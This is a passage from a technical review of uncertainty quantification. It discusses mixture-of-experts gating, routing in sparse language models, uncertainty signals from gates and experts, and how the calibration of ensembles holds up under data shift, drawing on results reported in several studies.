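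Ye and Borde tested the models on 30 successive quarters from 2018 to 2025 and trained each network from 30 random seeds. Their main score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual volatility across stocks, averaged over days. They counted a run as collapsed if its average loss, using a standard loss function for volatility forecasts, exceeded a fixed limit, which typically happens when a forecast is far too low.

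| Model | Rank correlation | Root mean squared error | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH | 0.520 | 0.264 | – |
| Linear model (ridge regression) | 0.527 | 0.234 | – |
| HAR, a standard volatility model | 0.532 | 0.235 | – |
| Single network of similar size | 0.542 | 0.232 | 3 of 30 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.541 | 0.236 | 24 of 30 |
| Base network with gated corrections | 0.547 | 0.230 | 0 of 30 |

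The gated corrections did best on every measure, with a small gain in accuracy and a large gain in reliability. A test on Japanese stocks showed a similar advantage over the single network. An ordinary mixture of experts was no more accurate than a single network and failed much more often.

Ye and Borde conclude that regime information belongs in the gate and not among the forecasting inputs. The case for keeping it out of the forecasting inputs is well supported. When the single network received the two regime variables as ordinary inputs, its correlation fell by 0.004 and all 30 runs collapsed. The evidence for putting it in the gate is weak, because removing the regime variables from the gate lowered the correlation by only 0.0004. Nearly all the improvement came from the frozen base and the small corrections. The gate could partly infer the regime from the stock's own recent volatility,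 which may be why the regime variables added so little.

The experts did not divide the data into clear regimes. On average, the largest gate weight was close to 0.25, the value for four equal experts. Versions that sent each case to a single expert did worse, whether they chose the expert with a gate or with a fixed rule based on volatility or industry. The model was therefore closer to an ensemble with slightly varying weights than to a set of specialists.

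The model's advantage over the single network was largest in turbulent markets. The correlation was higher by 0.021 on the most volatile tenth of days and by 0.032 during the Covid crisis of 2020, compared with 0.005 overall. Within ten days of a change of regime, the advantage was only 0.003. So the model helped during long periods of stress but not especially around changes of regime, when inferring the regime should matter most.

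*GateTS* (2025) argues that the usual gating mechanism is at fault because it fails to send patterns in time series to the right experts. It proposes a gate inspired by attention, the mechanism language models use to relate the words of a text to each other. Ye and Borde's results suggest another possibility, that for some problems a good shared model leaves little for specialised models to improve.

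### Sparse experts in language models

Many large language models use mixtures of experts to have many more weights without a matching increase in computation, rather than to model distinct regimes. Each expert is a block within one layer, and the router selects only a few experts for each token (a word or part of a word). Designers do not specify what each expert specialises in.

In top-$k$ routing, the router computes a score for every expert, keeps the $k$ highest and applies the softmax only to those. With $k = 2$ and scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, the first two experts get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two are not run. Every layer has its own router, so a token can go to different experts at each layer.

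Experts that receive no tokens do not learn, so training usually includes a load-balancing penalty. Ye and Borde's model, although not sparse, uses a simple version:

$$\lambda\sum_k \Bigl(\bar g_k - \frac{1}{K}\Bigr)^2$$

Here $\bar g_k$ is expert $k$'s average weight over a batch of training cases, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts, the sum is 0 if their average weights are equal and 0.75 if one expert receives all the weight.

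Experts can still specialise under load balancing. If a batch is half computer code and half French, two of the four experts can split the code equally and the other two can split the French equally, and the penalty is still zero. But if a batch contains only code, the penalty pushes the router to spread the code over all the experts. The penalty therefore leaves more room for specialisation when each batch is more varied.

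The evidence on what the experts learn is mixed. Mixtral, a model released in 2023, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. Its developers compared how it routed texts from different parts of the Pile, a large collection that includes scientific papers, philosophy and code. They found no obvious division by topic. Papers in physics, biology and philosophy went to much the same experts, and only a set of artificial mathematics problems was routed slightly differently. The patterns they found were more related to syntax. For example, indentation in code went to the same experts.

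*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at groups of experts in three models. In each, a small "standing committee" of experts received most of the routing weight regardless of subject. These experts seemed to handle syntax and the structure of reasoning, while less-used experts dealt with knowledge of particular fields.

Models with many small experts show more specialisation. OLMoE, an open model, has 64 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. Its developers found that some experts were much more active on code or scientific papers than on ordinary web text, and that others responded to particular kinds of words. They found much less of this in Mixtral. The number of experts may be part of the reason, since OLMoE can choose its eight experts in about 4.4 billion ways, while Mixtral, which chooses two from eight, has only 28 possible combinations.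 The models also differ in their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of expert size.

Experts can also specialise by language. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that routing depends strongly on the language of the text in the early and late layers. In the middle layers, texts with the same meaning in different languages tend to go to similar experts, so averaging over all layers would obscure how routing differs between them.

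These findings are compatible, because a few experts can do general work on every text while others specialise, and a comparison of average routing by topic will mostly pick up the general ones. It is less clear that the specialists correspond to regimes. An expert that is active on French may be handling a cluster of similar inputs with a computation that another expert could do equally well. Routing frequencies cannot show whether this is the case. A better test would be to disable the expert, or send its tokens to other experts, and see whether predictions get worse on French by more than on other text.

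## Reading uncertainty from the gate and the experts

An ensemble's uncertainty can be estimated only from its members' predictions. In a mixture of experts, the gate weights may also contain information about uncertainty. The formulas for ensembles apply to mixtures with small changes, but the results have a different meaning.

### Four candidate signals

For a given input, let $g_k$ be the gate weight of expert $k$, $p_{kc}$ its probability for class $c$, and $\bar p_c = \sum_k g_k\,p_{kc}$ the mixture's probability. With $H$ for entropy as before, there are four obvious candidates:

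$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{entropy of the mixed prediction}} \qquad \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \sum_k g_k H(p_k)}_{\text{gate-weighted mutual information}}$$

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_{kc} - \bar p_c)^2}_{\text{expert variance, class } c} \qquad \underbrace{-\sum_k g_k \log g_k}_{\text{gate entropy}}$$

This form of the expert variance comes from *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues, 2025). The variance measures each expert's distance from the gated prediction but weights all experts equally. The table shows how the signals differ for two experts that each give a probability for one event.

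| Gate weights | Experts' probabilities | Entropy of mixed prediction | Weighted mutual information | Expert variance | Gate entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

When both experts predict 0.9, the gate entropy is at its maximum even though the choice of expert makes no difference. When the gate puts almost all its weight on one expert, the mutual information falls to almost zero but the expert variance doubles, because the variance still includes the other expert at full weight.

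Which of these two reactions is better depends on why the gate rejected that expert. An expert trained on city streets may label a motorway badly, and its disagreement with the motorway expert is then a false alarm. The members of an ensemble all learned the same task, so their disagreement at least suggests that the data did not determine the answer, whereas disagreement between experts may only mean that one is outside its region. But if the gate has picked the wrong expert, the variance is the only one of the four signals that responds to the disagreement.

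The weighted mutual information can't exceed the gate entropy. It measures how much knowing which expert applies would reduce uncertainty about the outcome, and this can't be more than the uncertainty about which expert applies. So when the gate puts nearly all its weight on one expert, the weighted mutual information is close to zero, however much the experts disagree.

Even when the gate is right to be undecided, the spread between experts does not necessarily reflect epistemic uncertainty. In the earlier example, the outcome is $x$ or $-x$ plus noise, and the input doesn't reveal which. When $x = 1$, a perfect mixture has equally weighted experts at 1 and −1. The variance between their means is 1, and collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't change it. A formula that labels this variance epistemic is misleading, because only a new input variable that reveals the regime would remove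 it.

Three of the four signals also require experts that make complete predictions. Experts in most large language models don't make complete predictions, so only the gate entropy is available for these models, with one value per layer.

### A gate that is certain far from its data

Suppose a gate chooses between two experts based on one input, $x$. It gives the first expert a weight of $g_1(x) = 1/(1+e^{-2x})$, and all its training inputs were between −3 and 3.

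| Input $x$ | Weight of the first expert | Gate entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.365 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.00000004 |

The input at 10 is the only unfamiliar one, yet it has by far the lowest gate entropy, because the gate's scores depend on an input's distance from the boundary between the experts, not on its distance from the training data. An input of 0 has the highest gate entropy, even if it was the most common value in training.

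At $x = 10$ the weighted mutual information is at most 0.00000004 nats, even if the experts make opposite predictions. The mixture's prediction is effectively the first expert's, so only that expert's own predicted uncertainty can indicate that the prediction may be unreliable.

With several input variables, an example can also be unfamiliar in a way that doesn't affect the gate. If the gate separates road types by road width, heavy snow may not change the weights it assigns to the experts. A gate that takes a deep network's features as input is harder to analyse, because an unfamiliar image could land anywhere in that feature space, including close to the gate's boundary.

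### Highway and urban experts

Pavlitska and colleagues tested the signals on segmenting road scenes into road, cars, trees and so on. They split A2D2, an Audi driving dataset, by type of road. They trained one expert on 6,132 highway images and the other on 6,132 urban images, then froze both and trained a gate on the combined set. They tested the mixture on 2,842 new highway and urban images and on 1,421 "ambiguous" images, which showed scenes absent from the training data.

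The simple gate gave each expert one weight per image, and the classwise gate gave it a separate weight for each class. Pavlitska and colleagues tried each gate with and without an extra layer after the mixing step, which made four mixtures. They compared these with a single network that was trained on all the images and used Monte Carlo dropout, and with an ensemble that averaged the highway and urban experts equally.

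They also tried a "stacked" version of the entropy and the mutual information, which takes an equal average of the outputs of the mixture and the two experts. Even an expert with a gate weight of 0.01 then has about a third of the total weight. The stacked and weighted versions gave similar results.

All four mixtures segmented the images more accurately than the single network or the ensemble. On the ambiguous images they were also better calibrated by ECE, Brier score and negative log-likelihood, but not by the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence bin. Among the uncertainty measures, the entropy of the mixed prediction gave the most consistent results, mutual information was less reliable, and expert variance did worst throughout.

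Gate entropy was almost the same on the ambiguous images as on the familiar ones. A gate is least certain near its boundary, so if the ambiguous scenes fall between highway and city, as their name suggests, they should have been the easiest kind of unfamiliar input to detect from gate entropy.

The mixture's better calibration is little evidence of how mixtures compare with deep ensembles. As Pavlitska and colleagues point out, their ensemble was not a deep ensemble, because its two members had learned from different data. On a highway image, it gave half the weight to an expert that had only seen city streets. The experiment shows that gating two specialists works better than averaging them. An ensemble of two networks trained on all the images might have done better than either method.

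A further experiment comes closer to that comparison. On Cityscapes, another set of street scenes, the experts were all trained on the same images from different starting weights, and none specialised. The calibration figures for this experiment use the entropy of the prediction.

| Model | Overlap with true labels | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network with dropout | 0.641 | 1.8% | 0.160 |
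| Average of 2 networks | 0.640 | 1.7% | 0.156 |
| Average of 10 networks | 0.639 | 1.8% | 0.156 |
| Mixture of 2 experts | 0.628 | 1.9% | 0.159 |
| Mixture of 10 experts | 0.635 | 1.9% | 0.157 |

The plain averages perform slightly better than the mixtures. A gate can't choose usefully between experts that have no specialisms.

Pavlitska and colleagues also applied 19 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise and blur, to the highway and urban test images. The ensemble of the two specialists often had a lower ECE and Brier score than the mixture, but the mixture's signals separated correct regions of an image from incorrect ones better. That separation matters more for deciding which regions to check.

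That advantage depended heavily on the uncertainty signal. One summary score measures the share of image patches that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain, averaged over all possible uncertainty thresholds. With mutual information, the mixture scored 93.2%, the single network 84.8% and the ensemble 78.0%. With entropy, the single network scored 87.6%, the ensemble 79.5% and the mixture 79.0%. Pavlitska and colleagues judged expert variance the best of the mixture's signals under corruption, yet it had the lowest summary score, 71.9%.

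### The largest gate weight as a detector

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested the gate on inputs much further from the training data. The mixture had five experts and was trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. Its uncertainty score was one minus the largest gate weight, on the theory that a gate spreads its weight across the experts when an input is unfamiliar. The table gives the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 50% is chance.

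| Unfamiliar images | Mixture, gate weight | Single network, confidence | Deep ensemble, variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 72.1% | 85.9% | 87.7% |
| 50 unrelated classes from CIFAR-100 | 64.4% | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Random noise | 74.9% | 91.4% | 89.3% |
| Average | 70.5% | 86.7% | 88.3% |

The gate weight was better than chance but clearly worse than the confidence of an ordinary classifier, which requires no extra computation. Together with the driving study, this is fairly strong evidence against using an ordinary gate to detect unfamiliar inputs.

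The experiment does not test mixtures as a whole. Ray's experts were small heads on top of one shared network, the data had no obvious regimes to divide, and the mixture's class probabilities might have worked much better than its gate weights. The networks may also have been undertrained. Ray's single network reached 87.1% accuracy, while Zamyatin and colleagues reached 94.1% with the same type of network on the same dataset.

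### Gating by each expert's own variance

Since a separate gate can be confident for bad reasons, one alternative is to let the experts' own uncertainty set the weights. Aviv, Goldberger and Shavit (2026), in *MoGU*, do this for time-series forecasting. Every expert predicts a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$, and its weight is inversely proportional to the variance:

$$w_k = \frac{1/\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

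Suppose two experts, weighted 0.75 and 0.25, predict 10 and 14 with variances of 1 and 3. The combined forecast is 11. Its variance of 4.5 again splits into the average noise, 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5, and the spread between the experts, 0.75 × 1² + 0.25 × 3² = 3, which Aviv and colleagues call epistemic.

MoGU derives its weights and its variance from different assumptions, which don't quite fit together. Inverse-variance weighting is the best way to combine independent measurements of one true value, but under that assumption the combined estimate would have a variance of only 0.75. The variance of 4.5 assumes instead that the outcome comes from one of the two experts.

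MoGU's forecasts were usually more accurate than those of a mixture with an ordinary gate. With three experts based on iTransformer, an existing forecasting network, MoGU had the lower squared error in 18 of 28 comparisons and the ordinary mixture in 9. The ordinary mixture was more accurate in every comparison on electricity consumption. The new gate explains only part of MoGU's improvement. On three of four datasets of electrical transformer temperatures, roughly half to two thirds of the gain came from training the experts to predict a variance while keeping the ordinary gate. On the fourth, this intermediate version was more accurate than both MoGU and the ordinary mixture.

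Aviv and colleagues also compared 90% prediction intervals, after using recent errors to adjust every method's intervals so that coverage was close to 90%. These are the average widths on two of the datasets.

| Model | ETTh1 | ETTm1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, one width for all inputs | 2.01 | 1.72 |
| Single network, learned variance | 1.84 | 1.58 |
| Mixture, learned variances, ordinary gate | 1.81 | 1.55 |
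| MoGU | 1.80 | 1.51 |

Most of the narrowing comes from learning a variance at all, which a single network can do.

The spread between MoGU's experts was only weakly correlated with its absolute error. Across four datasets and two types of expert, the correlation was between 0.03 and 0.14, compared with 0.11 to 0.31 for the average noise. The spread did better on rank correlation, where it scored higher than the average noise in three of the eight cases. Adding the spread to the noise hardly changed the correlation in any of the eight.

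A gate of this kind relies on each expert's own estimate of its uncertainty. Training does not force an expert to predict a large variance for inputs it was not trained on. An expert that wrongly predicts a small variance there will dominate the forecast, so the overconfidence that came from the gate now comes from the experts.

### Random routers in language models

For sparse language models, *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, 2025) and *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) treat the router's decision as uncertain and leave the experts as they are.

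Part of the motivation is that routers are surprisingly unstable. Li added a small amount of noise to the router's input in Granite, a three-billion-parameter model from IBM, and compared the experts selected before and after. The score was the number of experts selected both times divided by the number selected at least once, so a router that picks eight experts and then replaces two of them scores 6/10. The standard router scored 0.65.

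The methods differ in what they make random. The table gives the calibration error on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice elementary science questions, and the extra computation per token when ten of Granite's 32 layers have a random router.

| Router | What is random | ECE | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 25.2% | – |
| Dropout | Which parts of its input the router sees | 3.7% | 2.32% |
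| SWAG | The router's weights, drawn from a Gaussian fitted to late training steps | 4.1% | 2.32% |
| Independent Gaussian scores | Each expert's score | 2.6% | 0.77% |
| Correlated Gaussian scores | All the scores jointly | 1.5% | 1.07% |
| Learned temperature | Which experts the router samples | 5.2% | 0.67% |

Accuracy stayed between 73.4% and 74.6% throughout. The router with correlated scores was the best calibrated, and it works as follows:

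1. A small network reads the token's representation and outputs a correction to each expert's usual score, along with a covariance matrix for the scores.
2. The router draws 35 sets of scores from that Gaussian distribution.
3. It applies the softmax to each set and averages the results.
4. It selects the experts with the highest averages and runs them once.

Averaging after the softmax gives more even weights when the scores are uncertain. Scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the higher score is equally likely to be 4 or 0, its weight is 0.98 half the time and 0.50 the other half, which averages to 0.74. A penalty during training keeps the Gaussian close to a unit-variance Gaussian centred on the original scores. Without the penalty, the network could shrink the variance to zero and return to ordinary routing.

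Because the experts run only once, the method needs very little computation compared with an ensemble. But the model makes only one prediction, so there are no separate answers to compare. The method represents uncertainty about which experts to use. If none of the experts is reliable on a subject, the router has no direct way to detect this.

Li and Wicker repeated the calibration test on two more models. Correlated scores reduced the ECE from 12.7% to 1.4% on a Qwen model and from 16.8% to 5.4% on a DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters. Again, accuracy hardly changed. These improvements are large, but the paper doesn't compare them with an obvious alternative, ordinary temperature scaling of the final probabilities. The baseline it calls temperature scaling instead changes how the router samples experts. Guo and colleagues' results on image classifiers suggest that a single temperature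 fitted to held-out answers could have removed much of the error.

The choice of layers also affects calibration and accuracy. On Granite, Li modified the layers whose routing was least stable. The ECE was 10.3% with random routers in only the last five layers and 19.4% with random routing in only the last layer. Random routing in the first two layers greatly reduced accuracy.

Both works also tested whether the router could recognise unfamiliar questions. After training Granite on OpenBookQA, Li asked it medical entrance exam questions. As in Ray's test, Li then computed how often a random unfamiliar question scored higher than a familiar one.

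| Signal | Standard router | Correlated Gaussian scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gate entropy | 67.9% | 69.2% |
| Total variance of the router's scores | – | 84.4% |
| Entropy of the final prediction | 76.2% | 85.3% |

Gate entropy was again the weakest signal, and making the router random barely improved it. The variance of the scores was much better, which makes sense, because a router can give one expert a high probability even when the scores behind it are uncertain. Li and Wicker conclude that this variance is a better signal than the entropy of the final prediction, but in Li's figures that entropy did slightly better, and it is available in any language model. On questions from grade-school science exams, which are closer to the training set, the score variance reached only 60.9% on the easy set and 70.9% on the hard one.

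The learned-temperature router should raise its temperature for unfamiliar tokens, but the temperature detected the medical questions only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Li's explanation is that training lowered the temperature for every input, despite a penalty against this. The same router's gate entropy scored 68.3% in Li's thesis but 83.4% in the later paper. The two sources agree on the other figures for that test, so the higher number needs confirmation.

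### Ensembles of mixtures

A single mixture cannot distinguish a regime that is hidden from a relation that it has not learned. An ensemble whose members are themselves mixtures can, at least in principle. Let member $m$ have gate weights $g_{mk}$, expert means $\mu_{mk}$ and variances $\sigma_{mk}^2$, and let $\mu_m$ be its combined mean and $\mu_*$ the average over all $M$ members. Applying the variance formula twice gives

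$$\sigma_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k g_{mk}\,\sigma_{mk}^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k g_{mk}(\mu_{mk}-\mu_m)^2}_{\text{spread between experts}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2}_{\text{spread between members}}$$

In the example with outcomes near 1 or −1, suppose the noise variance is 0.25. If every member gives half its weight to each value, the spread between experts is 1 and the spread between members is 0, because the members agree that the outcome is ambiguous. If half the members give all their weight to 1 and the other half give all theirs to −1, the spread between experts is 0 and the spread between members is 1. The averaged prediction is the same in both cases, with a total variance of 1.25, but the members disagree about the relation itself only in the second. The formula also works when the experts of different members don't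 correspond to each other, as is usually the case.

The spread between members has the same weaknesses as in any ensemble. It also compares only the members' means, so it would be zero for two members with the same mean but different regimes. The mutual information between the members' full distributions would show the difference.

Researchers first combined the two methods to improve accuracy and calibration, not to separate kinds of uncertainty. In *Sparse MoEs meet Efficient Ensembles*, Allingham, Wenzel and colleagues (2021) added sparse expert layers to vision transformers, image models that process a picture as a sequence of patches. Ensembling improved the likelihood of these sparse models about as much as that of ordinary ones, even though the sparse models already combine experts, and it helped whatever number of experts each patch used. Using more experts per patch took less computation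 than adding ensemble members, so Allingham and colleagues recommend doing that first.

Dividing a fixed number of experts among several members also improved the likelihood. Four members with eight experts per layer did better than two with 16, which did better than one with 32. Allingham and colleagues used this to build an ensemble whose members share every layer that has no experts. At the first expert layer, the model copies the image's representation once per member, and each copy then passes through its own subset of the experts, chosen by its own router. The model averages the copies' predictions. This matched the performance of deep ensembles with 30% to 45% less computation. Because the experts sit inside the layers and make no predictions, the model gives a spread between members but not between experts.

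Goring, Paoletti and colleagues (2026), in *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*, wanted to predict the single most likely outcome and to rank cases by how uncertain that prediction was. They used an ensemble of ten networks with three experts each, and every expert predicted a Gaussian. In this design, uncertainty can be read from both the gate and the experts.

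Variance is a poor measure for this purpose. If the two possible outcomes move from ±10 to ±100, the variance grows a hundredfold, even though the outcome is no harder to guess. Goring and colleagues instead measure the total length of the smallest set that contains a given share of the probability. This length stays the same when well-separated peaks move further apart. Their global version averages it over all shares.

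They tested the measures on three kinds of synthetic data, with one symmetric peak, one skewed peak or several peaks, and repeated each experiment 20 times. For each measure, they started with the most certain predictions and tracked how the average loss changed as they added less certain ones. The global version ranked the cases better than variance or entropy on all three kinds of data. Every measure did poorly on the data with one symmetric peak, probably because an ensemble of mixtures was too complex for that problem. The ranking used the total uncertainty and knowledge of the true distribution, so the experiment doesn't test whether the two kinds of spread separate ambiguity from ignorance in practice.

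## How calibration holds up when the data shift

Models usually make more mistakes on unfamiliar data, and their stated probabilities stay reliable only if confidence falls as much as accuracy. If a dirty camera lens reduces a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 60%, its average confidence must also fall from 90% to 60%. In most tests, confidence falls less than accuracy. Ensembles usually have a smaller gap between the two than single networks, but they rarely eliminate it.

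### Why calibration on familiar data is not enough

A model's calibration is an average over the inputs it receives, so it can fail when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a classifier gives a confidence of 0.8 to a group of images, half of them sharp and half blurred. It gets 95% of the sharp ones right and 65% of the blurred ones, so it is right 80% of the time and perfectly calibrated at that level. If nine in ten of the images given this confidence are blurred once the classifier is in use, its accuracy at that confidence falls to 68%, even though neither the classifier nor the correct label for any image has changed.

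Recalibrating on held-out data has the same weakness. An ensemble also averages its members' predictions, which lowers confidence when they favour different classes. Such disagreement tends to be more common on unfamiliar inputs, so confidence moves in the right direction, but nothing in the training of a deep ensemble makes it fall by the right amount.

### Corrupted images and scrambled ad data

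Ovadia and colleagues damaged the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five strengths each, which gave 80 shifted versions of each dataset. They compared an ensemble of ten networks with several other methods. The table shows the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the ECE across the 80 versions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, lower | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper | ImageNet, lower | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper |
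|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Every method got worse as the corruption grew stronger. At the lower quartile, dropout was slightly better calibrated than the ensemble on both datasets. The ensemble's calibration advantage appeared under strong corruption, where it was also the most accurate method, but its calibration error was still 11% or more on a quarter of the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. Ensembles of up to 50 networks did only somewhat better.

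The ImageNet results also show why ECE should be reported with a proper score. Dropout's median ECE was less than half the single network's, but its median Brier score was worse, at 0.754 compared with 0.733. The ensemble's Brier score was 0.667.

The ensemble lost its lead in calibration when the task was predicting whether people would click on an advertisement. Ovadia and colleagues created a shift in the data by replacing some categorical inputs with random values. The ensemble's median expected calibration error was 10.0%, compared with 9.7% for a single network and 8.5% for dropout. Temperature scaling made calibration worse, with an error of 11.3%.

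The ensemble still had the best median Brier score on these data, 0.366, against 0.385 for the single network. About a quarter of the examples were clicks, so a constant forecast of 25% would have scored about 0.375, which is better than the single network and only slightly worse than the ensemble. When random values replaced more than 60% of the categorical inputs, dropout overtook the ensemble on the Brier score too.

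The ranking of methods was otherwise fairly stable, but stochastic variational inference did best on rotated and displaced handwritten digits. This method learns a Gaussian distribution for each weight, and it proved hard to train on larger problems. Deep ensembles did best at classifying bacteria by their DNA, but they were still far from reliable. When the test included bacteria from unknown classes, fewer than 65% of the ensembles' predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct.

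### The direction of the error

ECE cannot distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, proposed keeping the sign:

$$\text{sECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr)$$

A negative signed error means overconfidence. The signed error equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, whatever the bins. Overconfidence in some bins can cancel underconfidence in others, so a model with a signed error of zero can still be miscalibrated. In the invented example of 20 predictions with an ECE of 0.175, the signed error is −0.095. In practice, the signed error and the ECE usually had nearly the same size, because most models were either overconfident in almost every bin or underconfident in almost every bin.

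The signed error lets us compare the fall in confidence directly with the fall in accuracy. Seligmann and colleagues tested models on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, and subtracting each model's signed error from its accuracy gives its average confidence.

| Corruption level | Single network, accuracy | Single network, confidence | Deep ensemble, accuracy | Deep ensemble, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
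| None | 92.5% | 97.0% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| 1 | 87.2% | 95.2% | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 80.5% | 93.3% | 83.8% | 86.5% |
| 5 | 68.9% | 90.6% | 73.3% | 80.8% |

Between the clean images and the most corrupted ones, the single network's accuracy fell by 23.6 points, but its confidence fell by only 6.4. The ensemble's accuracy fell by 21.1 points and its confidence by 13.3. The ensemble's confidence therefore fell about 63% as much as its accuracy, compared with 27% for the single network.

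### Shifts that occur naturally

Artificial corruption may not resemble the way data change in practice, so Seligmann and colleagues also used WILDS, a collection of datasets with real shifts. The table compares single networks with deep ensembles on the shifted test data. The ensembles had five members for the image tasks and four for the comments.

| Task | What changed | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, ensemble | Signed error, single | Signed error, ensemble |
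|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | Camera locations | 70.8% | 75.2% | −14.0% | −1.5% |
| Land use in satellite images | Years | 51.8% | 56.9% | −35.3% | −12.8% |
| Genetic treatments in images of cells | Experimental batches | 8.3% | 12.2% | −26.2% | −6.1% |
| Toxic comments, all groups | Evaluation split | 91.6% | 91.6% | −1.2% | −1.0% |
| Toxic comments, worst group | Only one group counted | 42.0% | 41.9% | −35.3% | −34.9% |

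On the three image tasks, ensembling removed about two thirds to nine tenths of the overconfidence. Much of that overconfidence was present even without the shift. On cell images from familiar batches, the single network already had a signed error of −23.2%, and the new batches added only three points. The ensemble's error went from −2.6% on familiar batches to −6.1% on new ones.

Ensembling made almost no difference to the toxicity classifier, whose members were all fine-tuned copies of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members started with such similar weights that they reached nearly the same solution. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the members of the image ensembles also started from one pretrained network, with only the last layer initialized at random. Both text tasks in the study used DistilBERT, so the failure may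 be specific to that model.

In the last two rows of the table, the toxicity classifier was well calibrated over all comments but overconfident by 35 points on the group where it was least accurate. Choosing the worst group after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast somewhat. But if comments from that group became more common, overall calibration would worsen without any change in the classifier.

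Ensembling lowers confidence whether or not the members are overconfident. On the camera-trap photographs, a network with a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights, was overconfident by 5.2 points, while an ensemble of such networks was underconfident by 4.6. Networks trained with SWAG were already underconfident by 4.2 points on clean CIFAR-10 images, and ensembling raised this to 9.9. At the strongest corruption, a single SWAG network was overconfident by only 1.2 points, while the ensemble was still underconfident by 8.2.

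The one large regression task was to estimate the wealth of areas in Africa from satellite images. The counterpart of the signed error there is the average difference between actual and intended coverage over a range of intervals. In the shifted test, coverage was 38 points too low for a single network and 28 points too low for the ensemble, compared with 35 and 23 points on familiar data. Seligmann and colleagues gave every prediction a standard deviation of 0.1, although the root mean squared error was about 0.5, and this fixed noise level probably caused the low coverage. Averaging five networks widened the intervals, but not enough to make up for the small noise estimate.

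### Eight image tasks and 420 models

The most extensive of these studies for image classification is that of Roschewitz and colleagues, who trained 420 models on eight tasks. All the shifts were natural or at least realistic:

- Two tasks used photographs of animals and objects, with different subtypes in training and testing, such as different species of bear.
- Camera-trap photographs came from new locations.
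- Photographs gave way to drawings, paintings and clip art.
- Mammograms came from other scanners.
- Chest X-rays came from another hospital database.
- Retinal photographs came from other countries and equipment.
- Tissue slides came from hospitals with different staining.

Some models started from random weights and others from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data. For each task, Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles from random combinations of three trained models. The members often had different architectures or pretraining, so these were not deep ensembles in the usual sense and were probably more diverse than three separately trained copies of one network.

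The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members, whichever recalibration method was used. The improvement was larger in the Brier score, which also reflects the ensembles' higher accuracy. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models did best on both familiar and shifted data.

The size of the foundation models does not explain their advantage. Among networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated, and one architecture was better calibrated after pretraining than when trained from scratch. It is harder to rule out that the foundation models' pretraining data included sketches, paintings and many kinds of animals, in which case some of the supposedly shifted data resembled data they were trained on. Such overlap is less likely for mammograms than for drawings.

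### Recalibrating before or after averaging

To combine temperature scaling with an ensemble, one can either fit a temperature for each member and average the scaled probabilities, or average first and fit one temperature to the result. Roschewitz and colleagues found that scaling before averaging always gave a lower calibration error on shifted data, but that scaling afterwards was better on unshifted data in five of the eight tasks.

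This is probably because two errors offset each other. In this invented example, each member is calibrated on familiar data before averaging.

| Data and order | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, scaled before averaging | 85% | 76% | 9 points too low |
| Shifted, scaled before averaging | 65% | 68% | 3 points too high |
| Familiar, scaled after averaging | 85% | 85% | 0 |
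| Shifted, scaled after averaging | 65% | 77% | 12 points too high |

Averaging the predictions of calibrated ensemble members makes the ensemble underconfident on data like the training data, and scaling the averaged predictions corrects this. On shifted data, that underconfidence offsets part of the overconfidence the shift causes, so removing it makes calibration worse.

In the example, scaling first is better on average only if more than half the cases are shifted. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend scaling first because it gave the better balance between familiar and shifted data in their tests. Someone who expects little shift has good reason to scale afterwards. The two errors also may not be similar in size. If a shift makes the cases easier, for instance because a new scanner takes clearer pictures, the underconfidence grows.

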